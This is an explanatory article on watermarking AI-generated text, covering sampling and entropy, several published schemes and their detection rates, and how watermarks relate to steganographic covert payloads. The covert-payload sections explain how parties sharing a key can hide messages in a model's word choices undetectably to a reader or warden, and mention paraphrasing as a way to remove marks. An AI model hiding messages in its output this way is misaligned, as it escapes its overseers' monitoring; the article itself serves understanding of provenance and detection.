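# Text Provenance Watermarks and Covert Payloads in AI-Generated Text

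## How a language model's random word choices can carry a hidden signal

A provenance watermark for AI-generated text is a hidden statistical signal in the choice of words, which indicates that a given provider's language model produced or processed the text. Steganography, a much older practice, hides a message inside ordinary-looking content so that its existence goes unnoticed. In machine-written text, both rely on the fact that a language model picks each word partly at random. Whoever controls the randomness can leave a pattern that readers will not see. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which announced a watermark for the company's Claude models, the European Union has since 2 August 2026 required AI providers serving its market to mark the content their systems generate.

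### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Language models write in tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues put a typical vocabulary at 50,000 tokens or more in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text written so far to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling, and adds it to the text.

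Anthropic gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "The weather today was cold and…". Few people would continue it with "sugary", but "grey" and "overcast" would both fit. Raschka's (2026) slides on the same watermark use nearly the same sentence and give the next word illustrative probabilities: 0.50 for "grey", 0.30 for "overcast", 0.15 for "gloomy" and 0.05 for "cloudy". A simple way to choose among them is to draw a random number between 0 and 1. The software writes "grey" if the number is below 0.50, "overcast" if it is from 0.50 to 0.80, "gloomy" if it is from 0.80 to 0.95, and "cloudy" if it is higher. In a thousand runs, it would write "grey" about 500 times.

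Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. The model first gives each token a raw score *z*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them, and lower values make the most probable token even more likely. If Raschka's odds hold at *T* = 1, then at *T* = 0.5 they become roughly 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01. The formula doesn't work at zero, so software takes the most probable token every time, although Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says a little variation can remain even then. When no choices are random, a watermark has no random choices to alter. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says several of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark when a customer changes the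 temperature or related settings from their defaults.

### Entropy, or how open a choice is

Entropy measures the openness of a choice in bits. For options with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂* and so on, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If one option has probability 1, the entropy is 0 bits. Two equally likely options, such as the sides of a fair coin, give 1 bit. A 70/30 choice gives 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or 0.88 bits, which is slightly less because guessing the more likely option is right 70% of the time. With Raschka's probabilities, the weather sentence has an entropy of about 1.65 bits, and lowering the temperature to *T* = 0.5 reduces it to about 1.17.

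Entropy adds up over a text. About fourteen 70/30 choices hold as much as twelve coin flips, which is 12 bits, but choices with only one possible outcome add nothing. Anthropic gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, where "Mathematica" is the only right continuation, so a watermark has no choice to influence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the sentence about the quick brown fox and a routine line of computer code. A person and a machine would continue either one the same way, so nobody could tell their versions apart, and forcing in an unusual token would damage the text. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson concludes more generally that text can't be watermarked where good answers have no entropy.

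Real output has less entropy than one might expect, and it is very unevenly spread. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, produced while reasoning through competition mathematics. Slightly more than half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the next token was nearly certain. The entropy was mostly in a minority of tokens, typically connecting words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose", while word endings and pieces of formulas were almost entirely predictable. Mathematics is an extreme case, and a short story would leave more room for a hidden signal.

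Training also affects how random a model's word choices are. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts average entropy into an effective number of next-token choices, so a value of 12 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. In the paper's main tests, on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, the additional training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of a reply, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to about 0.26. Those models are old now, but the drop suggests that short replies from a well-trained assistant may be harder to mark.

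### Replacing the dice with a key

A pseudorandom function is a keyed rule whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. *Watermarking for Generative Models* (Mantri and Wang, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines it as a family of functions, one for each key, that turn strings of *n* bits into strings of *m* bits. Under this definition, an efficient program that can submit inputs and see the outputs must have an advantage below 2^−λ in telling the function from a truly random one, where λ is a security parameter that the designer picks. The key has to be at least λ bits long, since otherwise an attacker could do better by guessing it.

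Dice forget, and a pseudorandom function does not. The same key and the same input always give the same output.

To build a watermark, the provider feeds the function its secret watermark key and the last few tokens of the text, then uses the output in place of the random number the software would otherwise draw. Anthropic compares this to a board game whose players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at some arbitrary place, instead of rolling a die. The game plays the same, but someone who recorded the moves and knew where to look in pi could later work out that the players had used it.

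Using a key to choose words, instead of choosing them at random, can leave each word's odds unchanged. According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, a word with a 70 per cent chance still comes up about 70 per cent of the time. Lecture slides from UC San Diego state more formally that the distribution of the next token is unchanged for someone without the key, while the sequence is deterministic for someone who has it. Some watermarks do change the odds, and in those that don't, the odds match only on average over the random values. With one fixed key, identical preceding words produce an identical draw, so repeated answers to the same question can be too similar unless the design prevents it. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) accept some loss of variety between responses in the setting they use for their experiments in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language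 model outputs*.

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, a technical post by the French AI company Mistral, uses coin flips to illustrate how a key holder can find evidence of the signal. Someone generates heads and tails from a pseudorandom function with a secret number as its key. The coin looks fair to everyone else, but the key holder can regenerate the flips and compare them with a recorded sequence. The chance that an ordinary coin would match all twelve flips is 1 in 4,096, and for twenty flips it is below one in a million. A match is strong evidence but not proof, because a person who checked 4,096 innocent sequences of twelve flips should expect about one match.

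A signal is harder to detect in text than in coin flips because the detector normally has the passage and the key but neither the prompt nor the model. It can recompute the random numbers but doesn't know what odds the model gave each word, so it checks whether the words agree with the random numbers more often than chance allows. This takes a longer sample than coin flips do. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in 2022 that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a prototype at OpenAI, where he was then working.

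### A mark of origin, or a hidden message

A provider that holds the key can recognise its own output by generating every reply with keyed draws and later running a detector over any text that somebody asks about. Aaronson wanted to make it harder to pass off a model's writing as a person's, whether for academic plagiarism, mass propaganda, or imitating someone's style to incriminate them. Most misuses he could think of depended on concealing the model's part. Detecting the mark indicates only that this key probably shaped some of the words. According to Anthropic, the result cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it heavily edited, and cannot show whether another company's model was involved.

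Two parties who share a secret can use the randomness in a model's word choices to send hidden messages. Encryption turns a message into bits that look random to outsiders, and these bits can replace the random numbers normally used to choose between words such as "grey" and "overcast". The recipient uses the secret to recover the message, called the covert payload, from the words, while other readers see only ordinary text. Entropy limits the payload's size, since an even choice between two words can carry at most one bit and a forced word carries none. A company can safely announce that it watermarks its text as long as the key stays private, whereas covert communication has failed once an outsider has good reason to suspect that it exists.

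People conflate watermarking with steganography. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, called Claude's watermark "a form of steganography". The description is partly right, because the signal is hidden in the word choices, but a plain provenance watermark carries no message beyond its own presence.

### Metadata, invisible characters and style detectors

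Several other techniques have similar names but fail in different ways. Signed metadata is a label attached to a file, outside its visible content. When Claude produces an image, Anthropic attaches a signed label using C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use. Any compatible tool can read the label without a secret key. Taking a screenshot or converting the file can remove the label. Copying text into an email also loses it, because the label stays with the original file.

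Mantri and Wang consider an alternative in which the provider uses its secret key to compute a code from the finished text and prints that code at the end. A false match is extremely improbable, but anyone can delete the code, so Mantri and Wang conclude that a useful mark has to be part of the wording itself.

Computer character sets include invisible characters that take up no space on the screen, and software can insert these between ordinary letters to mark a text. Claude's mark consists only of which words appear, and Anthropic adds nothing to the text, so Gruber's first guess that Claude used invisible characters was wrong. Dathathri and colleagues group special characters with rule-based synonym swaps as edits to existing text, and note that such edits can leave noticeable artefacts.

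Software such as GPTZero or Pangram classifies text by style, without any key, using habits of phrasing that are more common in machine writing. A large advantage is that it needs no cooperation from the company that made the model. But people share these habits, which is a serious weakness. Mantri and Wang mention the em dash, a supposed giveaway that many human writers use. Dathathri and colleagues report that these classifiers do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, may wrongly flag certain groups more often, including non-native speakers, and need retraining as machine prose becomes more like human prose.

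A watermark's false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that the detector wrongly flags, is based on the coin-flip arithmetic, so it depends much less on how a person writes, though writing style still has some effect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that in their scheme a repeated word pair scores the same way each time, so a very repetitive human text could accumulate matches by chance. Their preferred remedy is to count each pair only once.

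A provider could also keep a copy of everything its model writes instead of embedding a signal. Aaronson thought such a database might be necessary in some high-stakes legal cases. But answering questions about one text without revealing something about other people's use of the system is hard, and a match is weak evidence when any source would produce the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

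### What happens after the text leaves the provider

A watermark's practical value depends on whether it survives editing and deliberate attempts to remove it. Anthropic expects the mark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word, and Aaronson conceded in 2022 that paraphrasing by another AI would defeat the OpenAI prototype. How well watermarks survive changes between light editing and a complete rewrite is disputed.

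The figure of 1 in 4,096 applies to a coin unrelated to the key, so it doesn't measure how hard the mark is to fake. For text, Mantri and Wang call the corresponding guarantee soundness. They distinguish it from unforgeability, a stronger property that must hold even against someone who has studied examples of marked text. A scheme could almost never flag an unmarked essay and still let a forger attribute an invented statement to a company's model.

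A key might carry more information than its owner says. Anthropic states that nothing in its watermark or key would reveal a user, an organisation or a conversation. An outsider cannot confirm this from the text alone, because well-made keyed word choices look random whatever they encode.

Finally, schools, courts and regulators have to decide what they may infer from a detector's result. Anthropic describes a positive result as "not fully conclusive", since people use Claude to proofread and translate their own work. A negative result is even weaker evidence, because the passage may have been too short, come from a model without a watermark, or been paraphrased.

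## How provenance watermarks use the random choices

A detector that has the key but not the model's word probabilities needs a property of each word that it can recompute from the text. Published designs differ in which property they use and how strongly the key influences word choice.

### Green lists

The scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023 is the easiest to follow. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. In the strict version, the model may write only green tokens. Someone who doesn't know the lists will choose a green token about half the time, so 16 green tokens in a row are good evidence of a watermark. But the strict version can forbid the right word. "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and if "Obama" is red, the model has to write something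 else.

The softer version adds a bonus, δ, to the raw score of every green token before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used δ = 2 in one of their main tests, which multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. The bonus has a much larger effect when several tokens are plausible than when one is nearly certain. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the bonus raises the probability of "grey" from 50% to 88%. If "Obama" is red and has a probability of 99%, and the only alternative is green, "Obama" still appears 93% of the time.

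To check a text, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. For *G* green tokens out of *T*, with a green list that covers a share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The *z*-score measures how far the count of green tokens is above its expected value, in standard deviations. If the green and red lists are the same size, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, then *z* = 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use 4 as an example threshold, so the detector would flag this passage. That threshold gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000.

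A passage of 25 tokens with 16 green ones has nearly the same share of green tokens, 64% instead of 65%. But its *z* is only (16 − 12.5)/2.5, or 1.4, and about one in nine unmarked passages of that length would have at least 16 green tokens by chance.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the soft version on about 500 passages of 200 tokens, which OPT-1.3B, a small open model, wrote from news-style prompts. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens each, and the detector found the watermark in 98.4% of the passages, including all 375 with the most entropy. In most of the passages it missed, the model was reciting memorised human text.

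The green list is a biased scheme, meaning it changes the model's odds even when averaged over all possible keys. In the "Obama" example, the 1% alternative is sometimes green and sometimes red, but its average probability over all colourings rises to about 2.3%. That is a small change for one word, but a model makes thousands of such choices, and later designers have mostly tried to avoid the bias.

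### The Gumbel-max rule

Aaronson found a way to avoid it in 2022, shortly after starting his leave at OpenAI and before ChatGPT came out. His scheme is distortion-free: averaged over all keys, each token keeps exactly the probability that the model gave it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal2*, a paper from Meta, set out the rule as follows. The key and the last few tokens give every candidate token *v* a pseudorandom number *R* between 0 and 1, and the software writes the token for which

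$$R_v^{\,1/p_v}$$

is largest, where *p* is the token's probability. Take the weather sentence again, with a made-up set of keyed numbers:

| Candidate | Probability *p* | Keyed number *R* | *R* to the power 1/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

The software writes "overcast". "Cloudy" had almost as high a number, but because its probability is low, the software raises that number to the twentieth power, which makes it much smaller.

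This preserves the odds because the choice works like a race. Each candidate word covers a distance of −ln *R* at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish becomes the next word. Because these distances follow an exponential distribution, each word's chance of winning equals its share of the total speed. The speeds add up to 1, so over all possible keyed numbers, "overcast" wins 30% of the time and "cloudy" wins 5%.

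The detector recomputes *R* for each word in the text and gives the word a score of −ln(1 − *R*). In this example, "overcast" scores 2.3. Words in unmarked text average exactly 1 because the writer chose them without regard to the key. The sum of many such scores follows a known distribution, which the detector uses to calculate a false positive rate. Marked words tend to have high values of *R*, so their total is larger. How much larger depends on how much choice the model had at each word. If only one word was possible, it was chosen regardless of its *R*, so such words still average 1. The average rises to 1.5 when the model chose between two equally likely words, and to about 2.9 when it chose among ten.

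### The trouble with repeated prompts

The exact odds hold only on average over keys, but a provider may use the same key for months. 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), a Chinese news account of OpenAI's watermark, explains that with Gumbel-max, the same prompt gives the same answer, word for word, while the key stays the same. This is a drawback for anyone who wants several drafts or generates many answers to pick the best.

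Repetition also causes problems within a single text, because code and long chains of reasoning often repeat the same short runs of tokens, and each repeat produces the same keyed numbers. The probability of each word is then still correct on average, but the probability of the whole answer is not. Dathathri and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to use the key only the first time a run of tokens occurs and sample normally when it recurs.

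If the choice of word doesn't depend on the key, the text keeps all its variety but carries no watermark signal. Most designs that companies have published since Gumbel-max are attempts to strike a better balance between variety and signal.

### SynthID-Text and its tournament

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each word by a knockout tournament. The software draws a set of candidates from the model's probabilities, and a likely word can enter many times. It uses the key and the preceding tokens to compute a value for each word in every round. It then compares the candidates in pairs, keeps the one with the higher value, and breaks ties at random. The detector later recomputes the values of the words in a text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance.

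A tournament with a single match and values of 0 or 1 shows the effect. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely, and the key assigns 1 to "grey" and 0 to "overcast". "Grey" loses only if both entrants are "overcast", so it wins 75% of the time. It wins 25% of the time if the values are reversed and 50% if they are equal, so its average across keys is still 50%. The entrants are drawn at random each time, so a repeated prompt can produce a different answer, though more rounds strengthen the signal and leave less to chance.

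A tournament also has little effect on words that the model is nearly sure of. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.94, which fills almost every slot and wins whatever its value, while a token with a probability of 0.05 needs a high value to win. Some tournament settings preserve the model's probabilities on average, and others distort them.

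Google tested the design by serving a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic and comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to Anthropic, whose own watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference, and human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably damage individual answers, but weaker evidence about variety, because someone who rates one answer can't tell how similar the next ten would have been.

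### textGrain and the entropy budget

OpenAI announced its design, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. Its first author, Xiang Li, explained the idea to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, with another sentence about the weather. Without the watermark, the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% probability, so the scheme is unbiased. Under any single key, a repeated prompt can still produce either word.

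The price of this push is easy to calculate. An even choice has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88, so the key has used up about 12% of the model's freedom. textGrain sets a limit on that share, which its designers call the entropy budget, β:

$$H(\text{word}) - H(\text{word} \mid \text{key}) \le \beta\, H(\text{word})$$

At β = 0 the software samples normally and there is no watermark. A larger β gives the key more influence and the detector more evidence. The left-hand side is also the mutual information between the word and the key, which measures how much one reveals about the other, so the same number describes both the loss and the strength of the dependence. The limit applies to the average over keys, so a particular word under a particular key can lose more or less than its share.

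机器之心 goes through an example from OpenAI's technical report, in which the model has to continue "The morning was". The candidates are "warm" at 0.30, "cold" at 0.25, "mild" at 0.15, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" at 0.10 each. The software proceeds in four steps:

1. The key and the preceding tokens sort the words into random blocks. Here "warm" and "calm" have a combined probability of 0.40, "cold" and "sunny" have 0.35, and "mild" and "bright" have 0.25.
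2. The software builds a table with one row per block and several equally likely columns. Keyed numbers make some combinations of row and column more attractive than others. Optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that deals with moving goods at the lowest cost, shifts probability towards the attractive combinations until the budget runs out. Each row must still add up to its block's original probability.
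3. The key picks a column, which in the example changes the odds of the blocks to 0.04, 0.69 and 0.27.
4. The software draws a block at these odds with fresh randomness, and then a word from the block in the model's original proportions. It gets "cold".

Under this key, the chance of "cold" rises from 25% to 49%, and the chance of "warm" falls from 30% to 3%. Another column would favour other blocks. Working with blocks also saves computation, since solving the transport problem at every step for a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens would be far too slow.

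Much as with Gumbel-max, the detector scores each word by how high the keyed number was for the block it came from, then adds up the scores. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove that this design loses some detection power. They consider texts in which word choices become more predictable as the text gets longer. On unedited text of *n* tokens, a Gumbel-max watermark stays detectable as long as the chance of any word other than the most likely one shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, that chance has to shrink more slowly than 1/√*n*, a much stricter condition. They attribute the loss to the limited number of columns and not to the budget, because they constructed another unbiased scheme that uses the same entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

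Theorems of this kind describe very long texts and don't predict how well a detector will work on 400 tokens. Comparing textGrain with plain Gumbel-max is also a little unfair, because Gumbel-max gets its strength by giving up all variety. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's own tests found textGrain at least as good as the alternatives the company tried, including SynthID-Text. OpenAI also suggested that the watermark causes no practical loss of quality, since its Astra model showed no meaningful decline on several standard benchmarks with the watermark on (樊).

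### TextSeal2 and Keyrings

Meta's first design, TextSeal, restored variety to Gumbel-max by using two keys and flipping a coin before each token to choose between them. The detector has no record of the coin flips, so it has to average the scores from both keys, though only one carries any signal for each token. Sander and colleagues calculate that this halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of √2. A detector would need about twice as much text to detect the watermark as reliably as with one key.

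TextSeal2, its successor from late 2026, merges the two keys into a single set of keyed values and blends in fresh noise, a technique that Sander and colleagues took from an earlier scheme named AutoMark. It replaces the *R* of the Gumbel-max rule with

$$\tilde{R}_v = \Phi\!\left(\rho\, G_v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_v\right)$$

Here *G* is the merged keyed value, η is the new noise, and Φ converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1. The setting ρ works like textGrain's budget. At ρ = 1 the key fully determines the random choices, as in plain Gumbel-max, and at ρ = 0 the software samples normally. At every setting, the odds match the model's exactly on average. The detector scores the merged value directly, so no signal is lost to a coin flip.

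Much of the paper is about a problem caused by speculative decoding, which providers often use to speed up a large model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them in a single pass, keeping those that suit its own probabilities and replacing the first one that doesn't. In Meta's experiments, about a third of the text consisted of these replacements. Earlier designs either left them unmarked, split the signal between keys or accepted fewer drafts. TextSeal2 instead chooses the replacement with the same keys by reusing what remains of the first race. When one candidate finishes, the distances the others still have to run are as random as new lanes would be.

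Sander and colleagues compared the designs at equal variety on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, which answered everyday questions in 200 tokens. With ordinary generation at a false positive rate of 0.1%, TextSeal2 detected 91% of the answers, textGrain and SynthID-Text 89% each, and the original TextSeal 81%. The differences among the top three are within the margins of error. With speculative decoding, TextSeal2 detected 89%, TextSeal 71%, textGrain 67% and SynthID-Text 50%. textGrain reached 84% with OpenAI's method for speculative decoding, but that method produced about 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta also measured a delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds per token for textGrain's table, or 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down version.

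Mistral published a rival, Keyrings, on 2 December 2026. It uses the Gumbel-max rule, but Mistral holds several keyrings, each containing a number of secret keys, and the software picks one keyring at random for each request. Two people who type the same prompt will usually get different keyrings and so different answers. Because the detector doesn't receive the keyring used for a request, it has to allow for all of them, and each extra keyring raises the chance of an accidental match. Mistral tried between 1 and 64 keyrings, and can add AutoMark's noise for more variety.

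Mistral's detector, TextOrca, returns a deliberately cautious estimate of how likely the score would be in unmarked text. Mistral reports that Keyrings detected 91–95% of marked 256-token outputs from the company's ML4 model at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In these tests, it outperformed SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2 when the methods reduced variety by the same amount. Mistral also proved the method's guarantees in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but the proofs don't establish that it outperforms the other methods.

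OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have each tested their own design against others and found that it did at least as well. They used different models, texts and lengths, and each company was presumably better at tuning its own method than its competitors', so these comparisons are a poor basis for choosing a watermark. The difficulty with speculative decoding does look real, however.

### Which products carry a watermark

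InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has integrated SynthID-Text into Gemini's production infrastructure. In 2024, Google DeepMind and the model-sharing company Hugging Face publicly released a version for other people's models, alongside Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*.

Anthropic marks text worldwide, both in its own products and on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's help page lists 19 models with text watermarks:

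- Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2
- Opus 3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5
- Sonnet 4.5, 4.6, 5 and 5.5
- Haiku 4.5 and 5.5

Anthropic's warning about changed sampling settings applies to six of these models: Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. The warning covers temperature, top_k and top_p. Top_k restricts the draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top_p restricts it to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. A developer using one of the six models could therefore produce unmarked text unintentionally by changing these settings.

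OpenAI took a narrower approach. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". The company said in October that it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the European Union over the following weeks, on all plans. Developers anywhere can turn on the watermark for selected models, but it is off by default. Rijo quotes the company as saying it is "not making text watermarking a global default at launch". An essay from ChatGPT may therefore be watermarked for a student in Paris but not for one in New York.

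Meta has released the code for TextSeal2, but most people can't use the detectors for any of these marks. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, quotes Aaronson as "gratified" that the law behind the rollout passed but "disappointed" at the lack of effective tools for the public.

### How often detectors find unedited text

The published detection rates apply to text that nobody has changed since the model wrote it.

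| Design | Text | Length in tokens | False positive rate | Share detected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | News-style, OPT-1.3B | 200 | 0.003% | 98.4% | Kirchenbauer and colleagues |
| textGrain | Psychology | 200 | 1% | about 80% | OpenAI, via Rijo |
| textGrain | Psychology | 400 | 1% | about 95% | OpenAI, via Rijo |
| TextSeal2 | Everyday questions, Qwen3.5-9B | 200 | 0.1% | 91% | Sander and colleagues |
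| Keyrings | Outputs of ML4 | 256 | 0.1% | 91–95% | Mistral |

The table is probably not a reliable ranking, since the oldest and crudest design, the green list, has the best figure. It was tested on OPT-1.3B, a raw model without the later training that makes assistants so predictable, which left more room for a signal. The green list also strongly favored its chosen words, even though this biased the text.

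textGrain shows how much the conditions matter. OpenAI found about 80% of 200-token passages with a false positive rate of 1%. Meta, testing the same design on another model at the same length, found 89% while allowing only a tenth as many false alarms. Neither figure has to be wrong. A provider can raise the budget and detect more, at the cost of variety, or lower it and detect less, and a model with more open choices will help at any budget. A detection rate without the model, the subject and the strength of the watermark means little.

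Two hundred tokens is about 150 English words, or a long paragraph. At OpenAI's rates, the detector would miss one in five psychology passages of that length and one in twenty of about 300 words.

### Why code, mathematics and short texts hold little signal

Evidence from a watermark accumulates slowly. In the green-list test, the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation grows with its square root. A text that is 65% green needs about 180 tokens to reach *z* = 4. If the model has less freedom in choosing tokens and only 55% are green, the surplus is a third as large and the text must be nine times as long, or 1,600 tokens.

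Better design can't fully overcome this limit. Sander and colleagues prove that no distortion-free watermark can gain more evidence per token than the entropy it removes. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires roughly 10 bits of evidence. Li's 70/30 push supplies at most 0.12 bits per choice, so a text would need some 84 choices as open as "warm" or "cold", and most words are less open than that. The lowest entropy that Yang and colleagues measured at the start of an assistant's reply was about 0.26 bits per token. At that level, even a key that used all the entropy would need nearly 40 tokens, so a one-line answer would be too short.

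Wang and colleagues found that in mathematics the next token is usually determined by the text before it. Anthropic gives the example of "2 + 2 =", which has only one correct next token. Consistent with this, Rijo reports that OpenAI's detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics and other content with little flexibility in wording.

Code also leaves little for a watermark key to influence, because a wrong symbol can stop a program from running. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, a 2025 paper on watermarks for predictable text, describes the next token in programming as nearly deterministic. However, Anthropic notes that code comments are ordinary prose and can carry a mark. A heavily commented program may therefore be detectable even if an uncommented one of the same length is not.

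If a writer asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, Anthropic says the watermark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. In a translation, the watermark can extend throughout the text because Claude chooses every word.

Li told 樊 that the method should work in any language, but that settings tuned on English can't simply carry over to Chinese, which has a different vocabulary and statistics. The 80% and 95% figures may therefore not hold for Chinese text.

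Academic comparisons suggest the weakness is general. In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues tuned eight watermarking methods and tested them on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. The methods tended to perform inconsistently across those levels.

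## What separates a watermark from a covert payload

Cryptographers defined what it takes to hide a message long before language models could write essays, and their definitions fit both watermarks and covert payloads well.

### The prisoners and the warden

Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape while the warden reads every letter they exchange. If he finds a code or an encrypted passage, he puts them both in solitary confinement. Encryption alone isn't enough, because scrambled characters show that they have something to hide, so their letters must also look ordinary.

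There are two standard ways to make that precise. The information-theoretic definition compares the probabilities of innocent texts, *C*, with those of texts that hide a message, *S*, using a quantity called relative entropy:

$$D(P_C \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_x P_C(x)\log_2\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}$$

If the relative entropy between honest text and text with a hidden payload is zero, both have the same probabilities, and a warden can only guess which is which, no matter how much computing power he has. Suppose an honest writer uses "grey" and "overcast" equally often, and a clumsy hiding method uses "grey" 60% of the time. The relative entropy is then about 0.03 bits per choice. The warden learns almost nothing from one sentence, but 500 such choices give him about 15 bits of evidence, which is more than enough to detect the payload.

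The complexity-theoretic definition limits the warden's computing time but lets him choose the hidden messages. He interacts with either the genuine source of letters or a system that hides his chosen messages, and has to work out which. The system is secure if no efficient warden does noticeably better than chance. This guarantee is weaker, because a warden with unlimited computing time might still succeed, but it allows a short key to protect a long correspondence. Such systems exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography already relies on this assumption.

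### Where the two uses differ

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes text watermarking as a special case of steganography in language. According to the paper, the main historical difference is that watermark designers care much more about avoiding damage to the text. The definitions suggest four more differences. All five are inferences about typical cases, and a particular system can depart from any of them.

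| | Provenance watermark | Covert payload |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the message | One yes-or-no fact | As many bits as the text can hold |
| Who must not notice | Readers should notice no loss of quality, but may know about the mark | Everyone except the recipient |
| Who controls the sampler | The provider | The sender, who may be a provider or someone running their own model |
| Edits to the text | The mark should survive modest ones | The basic definitions promise nothing |
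| False positives | Must be very rare | Usually do little harm |

The second row is not clear-cut. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, call undetectability "imperative for steganography" but are less sure that watermarks need it, since a provider might accept a detectable change if the writing stayed good. They aim for it anyway because nobody can measure quality in every use of a language model. If no efficient test can detect the change, no efficiently computable measure of quality can have fallen.

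Control of the sampler also affects what a scheme can achieve. In classical steganography, the sender can only draw samples from the source of innocent texts. Software that runs a language model has access to the probability of every token. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) uses these probabilities to measure the entropy of a reply so far, and begins the watermark only when there is enough. Earlier steganographic schemes generally had to assume that the source was random enough, or became detectable when it wasn't.

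The warden in both definitions only reads the text, but real censors have also edited it. During the Second World War, American postal censors rephrased telegrams, and one changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased". The recipient asked in reply whether father was dead or deceased, so the exact word had probably been the message. A sender can try again if a covert message fails, but a school has little use for a watermark that disappears after one substitution.

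False positives matter for a similar reason. A student whose own essay triggers a watermark detector may be accused of cheating, whereas Bob can ignore the gibberish he extracts from a letter with no hidden message. Christ and colleagues therefore require soundness for every text written independently of the key.

### How theory joins them

Christ and colleagues note that the steganographic definition, carried over to watermarks, gives undetectability. In their version, an efficient program *D* can send any prompts it likes to two systems. One is the ordinary model *M*. The other is either *M* again or the watermarked model *W* with a secret key *k*, and *D* has to say which:

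$$\left|\Pr[D^{M,M}=1]-\Pr[D^{M,W_k}=1]\right| \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

The right-hand side shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the key length λ grows. This condition is much stronger than being distortion-free. Gumbel-max with one key is distortion-free but fails this test almost immediately, because *D* can submit the same open-ended prompt twice and get the same answer.

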